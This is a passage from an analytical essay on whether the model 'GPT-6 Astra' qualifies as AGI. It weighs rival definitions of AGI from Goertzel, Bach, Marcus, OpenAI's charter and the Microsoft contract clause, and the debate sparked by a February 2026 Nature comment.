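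Experiments can test whether language training spreads to everything else. If a model trained only on text remained very poor at some large area of thought, however much text it was trained on, language would not be AGI-complete. But his dispute with Morris and colleagues over how well a general system has to do its tasks is about the meaning of "AGI", so further tests of those early models cannot settle it. On his view, nothing Astra did in September could have made it the first AGI.

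### Creativity, efficiency and continued learning

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and isn't convinced that it is AGI. He told Musser that it does only what he could do on his own, but faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

Goertzel says Astra isn't creative, while Altman expected it to invent things that matter. This looks like a dispute about facts. Axios reports that Astra helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, which is some evidence for Altman, although "helped" leaves open who had the idea. A record of who contributed what would be useful, and so would a major discovery that Astra made with little guidance. But Goertzel could call even that discovery a clever combination of known methods, unless he had said in advance what observable behavior would count as a creative spark.

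Goertzel's comparison of Astra with himself is very demanding, because many people with general intelligence can't do anything that he couldn't do on his own. He also considers the human level arbitrary, so the comparison is better evidence about how useful Astra is to him than about whether it is general.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how the models learn. He says a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the entire internet, and would be more compact than a person and learn better from far less text. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill. Bach and Brockman could agree on all of Astra's scores and on how much text it was trained on, yet still disagree about whether it is intelligent. A small model that reached the same level after training on a few thousand books should change Bach's mind far more than new results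 from the same kind of training.

A third demand is that a system keep learning after its release, which Brockman's Stratechery interviewer suggested might be necessary for AGI. Brockman answered that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, not whether it stores a memory in the model's weights or in notes that it writes to itself. He said that plain notes had gone "unreasonably far".

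Brockman has a good case that notes can count as memory, for the same reason that Wang's program NARS can learn without rewriting its built-in rules. We don't yet know how much a system can learn this way, but an evaluator could test it by putting Astra in an unfamiliar job for six months, with its notes, and comparing its progress with that of a new employee. If the employee kept improving and Astra levelled off in the second week, Brockman's answer would look much weaker. If they improved at the same rate, a critic who still insisted on changes to the weights would be asking for a particular mechanism rather than the ability to learn.

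### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus's first reaction to Astra, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was mixed. He called the model impressive and welcomed its use of symbolic notes to keep track of the ARC-AGI-3 games, since he has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world. He said the key unknown was how robust this ability would be, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

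In his answer to Huang three days later, Marcus pointed to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who is optimistic about AI progress. They made the bet at 10:1 odds after Brundage left OpenAI. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

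Marcus's list is a much better basis for an argument than Huang's post, because we can test whether a system does these things. Astra has made obvious progress towards two of them, with the ARC-AGI-3 games and its work on formalising the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, though these results don't show that it can handle "almost any" game or an arbitrary proof. A clear run of successes on the list ought to change Marcus's view, since he chose the tasks.

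The standard is too high for ordinary human intelligence, though. One reader of the bet pointed out that few people could write a prizewinning book or make a paradigm-shifting discovery, and Forrester says that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Three of the ten tasks require work of prizewinning quality, so a system that has to complete eight must do at least one thing that almost nobody does in a lifetime.

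The list is still useful. The AGI Society describes eight successes as strong *evidence* of generality, and a demanding test can provide that. Winning an Olympic marathon shows that a runner is fit, but most fit people couldn't win one. Similarly, Astra's failure to complete eight of the ten tasks doesn't show that it isn't AGI. Forrester also notes that Marcus had helped to develop the psychometric definition of AGI, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. By switching to the ten tasks, Marcus set a higher standard, although he had made the bet long before Astra existed.

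Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a clear factual prediction, but whether such failures would matter depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI has to match *all* human cognitive abilities, as Walsh assumes, one trivial failure is enough to rule Astra out. If it has to match most of them, we would need to know how many failures there are and how serious they are.

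### Most economically valuable work

Under OpenAI's charter, a system is AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at "most economically valuable work", though Brockman didn't use this definition. It is about performance but doesn't specify a benchmark. Evidence could in principle show whether Astra meets it, but Astra would have to be tested on a fair sample of paid work, and on whole jobs rather than just the parts that are easy to set as exercises.

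That evidence was missing in September. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. A high score on GDPval would have been more relevant to the charter than video game results, however many games were tested.

The charter doesn't say how to count work, so Majumdar's point about distributions of tasks applies to the word "most" too. Much paid work is physical, such as lifting, cleaning, cooking or driving, so a system without a body could be brilliant at office work and still not meet the charter's definition. DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks, so the same system could be AGI on that scale but not under OpenAI's charter.

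OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Speaking to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asked which humans this meant, what the systems had to be smarter at, and which tools they could use. She concluded that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against, so public evidence can't show that it is AGI. Unlike Walsh, she isn't predicting that Astra will fail at something. An agreed definition with a matching test might change her mind, but a better score wouldn't.

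### A definition worth $100 billion

Under its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so for several years a great deal of money depended on what the term meant. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for such a contract.

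In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI in 2023. According to The Decoder's summary, a system had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, around $100 billion.

A profit target is easy to measure, but it's a strange way to classify intelligence because profit depends on the market as well as the model. Suppose two companies own identical copies of a model. One is the only seller in its market and could make $120 billion, while the other has ten competitors and could never make more than $5 billion. Under the profit condition, the first company could have AGI and the second couldn't, even with the same model. The profit figure was useful in the contract because it specified when investors would have their money, but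 it's very weak evidence of a model's intelligence.

From October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged, but on 27 April they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and that OpenAI would continue its revenue-share payments through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

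Brockman also told reporters in September that the term no longer had any effect under a contract. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have affected Microsoft's rights, and under the October 2025 terms it would have gone to the panel. By the time he welcomed everyone to the AGI era, saying so had no legal consequences under the agreement.

### The February argument in *Nature*

Months before Astra, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen made a much more careful case that machines already had general intelligence. They published it as a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their argument.

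Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say we can still tell that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. We judge whether other people understand by their conversation and their solutions to problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. Chen and colleagues think the same standard, applied fairly, shows that current language models are generally intelligent. They say we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

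They then answer the objection that language models don't set their own goals by arguing that an oracle that spoke only when asked a question could still be intelligent. They answer the objection that the models lack bodies by arguing that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. They answer the objection, similar to Bach's, that the models need far too much data by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year.

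The chess reply is right about chess but doesn't answer the objection. The two masters have the same skill, but most people would say the one who needed a year had more talent for the game. Chen and colleagues are right on this point if intelligence is skill, and Bach is right if it is efficiency in acquiring skill, so the disagreement here is about the definition of intelligence and not about the models.

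Several philosophers criticised the argument in the comments under the Daily Nous report. Daniel Story found it inconsistent because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. If some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, the alien on the radio may be very intelligent without meeting the definition. Chen and colleagues could fix this by leaving out physical tasks, as Google DeepMind does, but they would have to say so. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related objection that they shift from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI.

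Tim Maudlin objects that a big enough look-up table could, in principle, give a suitable answer to anything a person typed without being intelligent at all. Legg and Hutter would disagree, so this is a dispute about the meaning of "intelligent". Maudlin also makes an argument about evidence that doesn't depend on the table. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say partly because we know they have brains like ours. If shops were full of convincing fake fruit, we would be right to stop trusting our eyes at the grocer's. Similarly, he thinks knowing how a computer produces its answers should change what we conclude from them.

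That is a good reason to look at mechanism, but it doesn't show that language models resemble the table. A plain table contains only answers prepared in advance, so it can't help with a problem that nobody has solved. Maudlin says that output alone would never persuade him. Research on the models' inner workings might persuade him if it showed that they solve problems in ways appropriately similar to ours.

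### Performance or mechanism

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with general intelligence, which originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations.

Their best evidence is an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources. Language models often reached the same verdict as human evaluators, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. A test that recorded only the verdicts would not have shown this difference. The finding is a factual one about particular models, and anyone can repeat the experiment on newer ones. If Astra were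 as cautious as people are, this evidence would no longer count against it.

They also discounted AI's early solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That explanation doesn't fit the famous problems that AI has solved since. In addition, they cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do, so even a very capable system would raise productivity very little if few companies used it.

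They also object to judging intelligence by behaviour without considering the mechanism behind it, yet the formal definition they cite as the original standard, Legg and Hutter's, judges agents only by the rewards they earn. Their objection makes more sense as one about evidence. Two systems with the same benchmark scores can behave very differently when conditions change, and knowing how each works would help predict which will fail. On that reading, they and Chen and colleagues both care about performance but disagree about how far the existing results extend to untested situations. More tests in unfamiliar conditions could narrow that disagreement.

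### Whether to keep the word

Some critics want to drop the question. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI carry social and political values, because somebody has to decide which abilities matter and to whom. They say these choices shouldn't be left to a few companies. In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna connect the idea of a general intelligence that can be measured and ranked with the history of IQ testing and eugenics. They treat talk of AGI largely as hype.

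This criticism applies readily to OpenAI's charter. Johnson told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition puts productivity above care, ethical judgement and responsibility. The usual statistics count a nanny's paid childcare as "economically valuable work", but not the same care given by a parent at home. Under the charter's definition, an AI's progress towards AGI could therefore change because more parents hired nannies, even if the AI itself stayed the same.

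Choosing a definition of AGI involves values, as the critics say, but once someone has chosen one, whether a system meets it is a matter of fact. Similarly, a poverty line reflects a judgement about what people need, but whether a family's income is below it is a fact. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a good argument for stating the values openly and letting more people take part in the choice. The same argument gives less support for giving up definitions, since any goal that replaced AGI would involve values too.

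The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects a different complaint, that the term must always have been empty because nobody can agree whether AGI is here. He argues that vagueness close to a goal doesn't show that the goal was incoherent. A ship's crew a thousand miles out can sail for the coast of Portugal without any confusion. When they arrive, they may find that the tide moves the waterline by fifty metres and that nobody can say exactly where the sea ends, but this doesn't mean there was never a coast.

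This works well for much of the history of AGI. In 2010, no existing machine met any definition in serious use, so researchers could aim for AGI without settling the details. It also explains why Brockman's "blurry thing" needn't be an evasion. But only part of the present disagreement is about where to draw the line. Bach wants a system that learns from little data, while OpenAI's charter requires one that outperforms people at paid work. These goals look similar when machines are far from both, but a system can reach one and still be far from the other.
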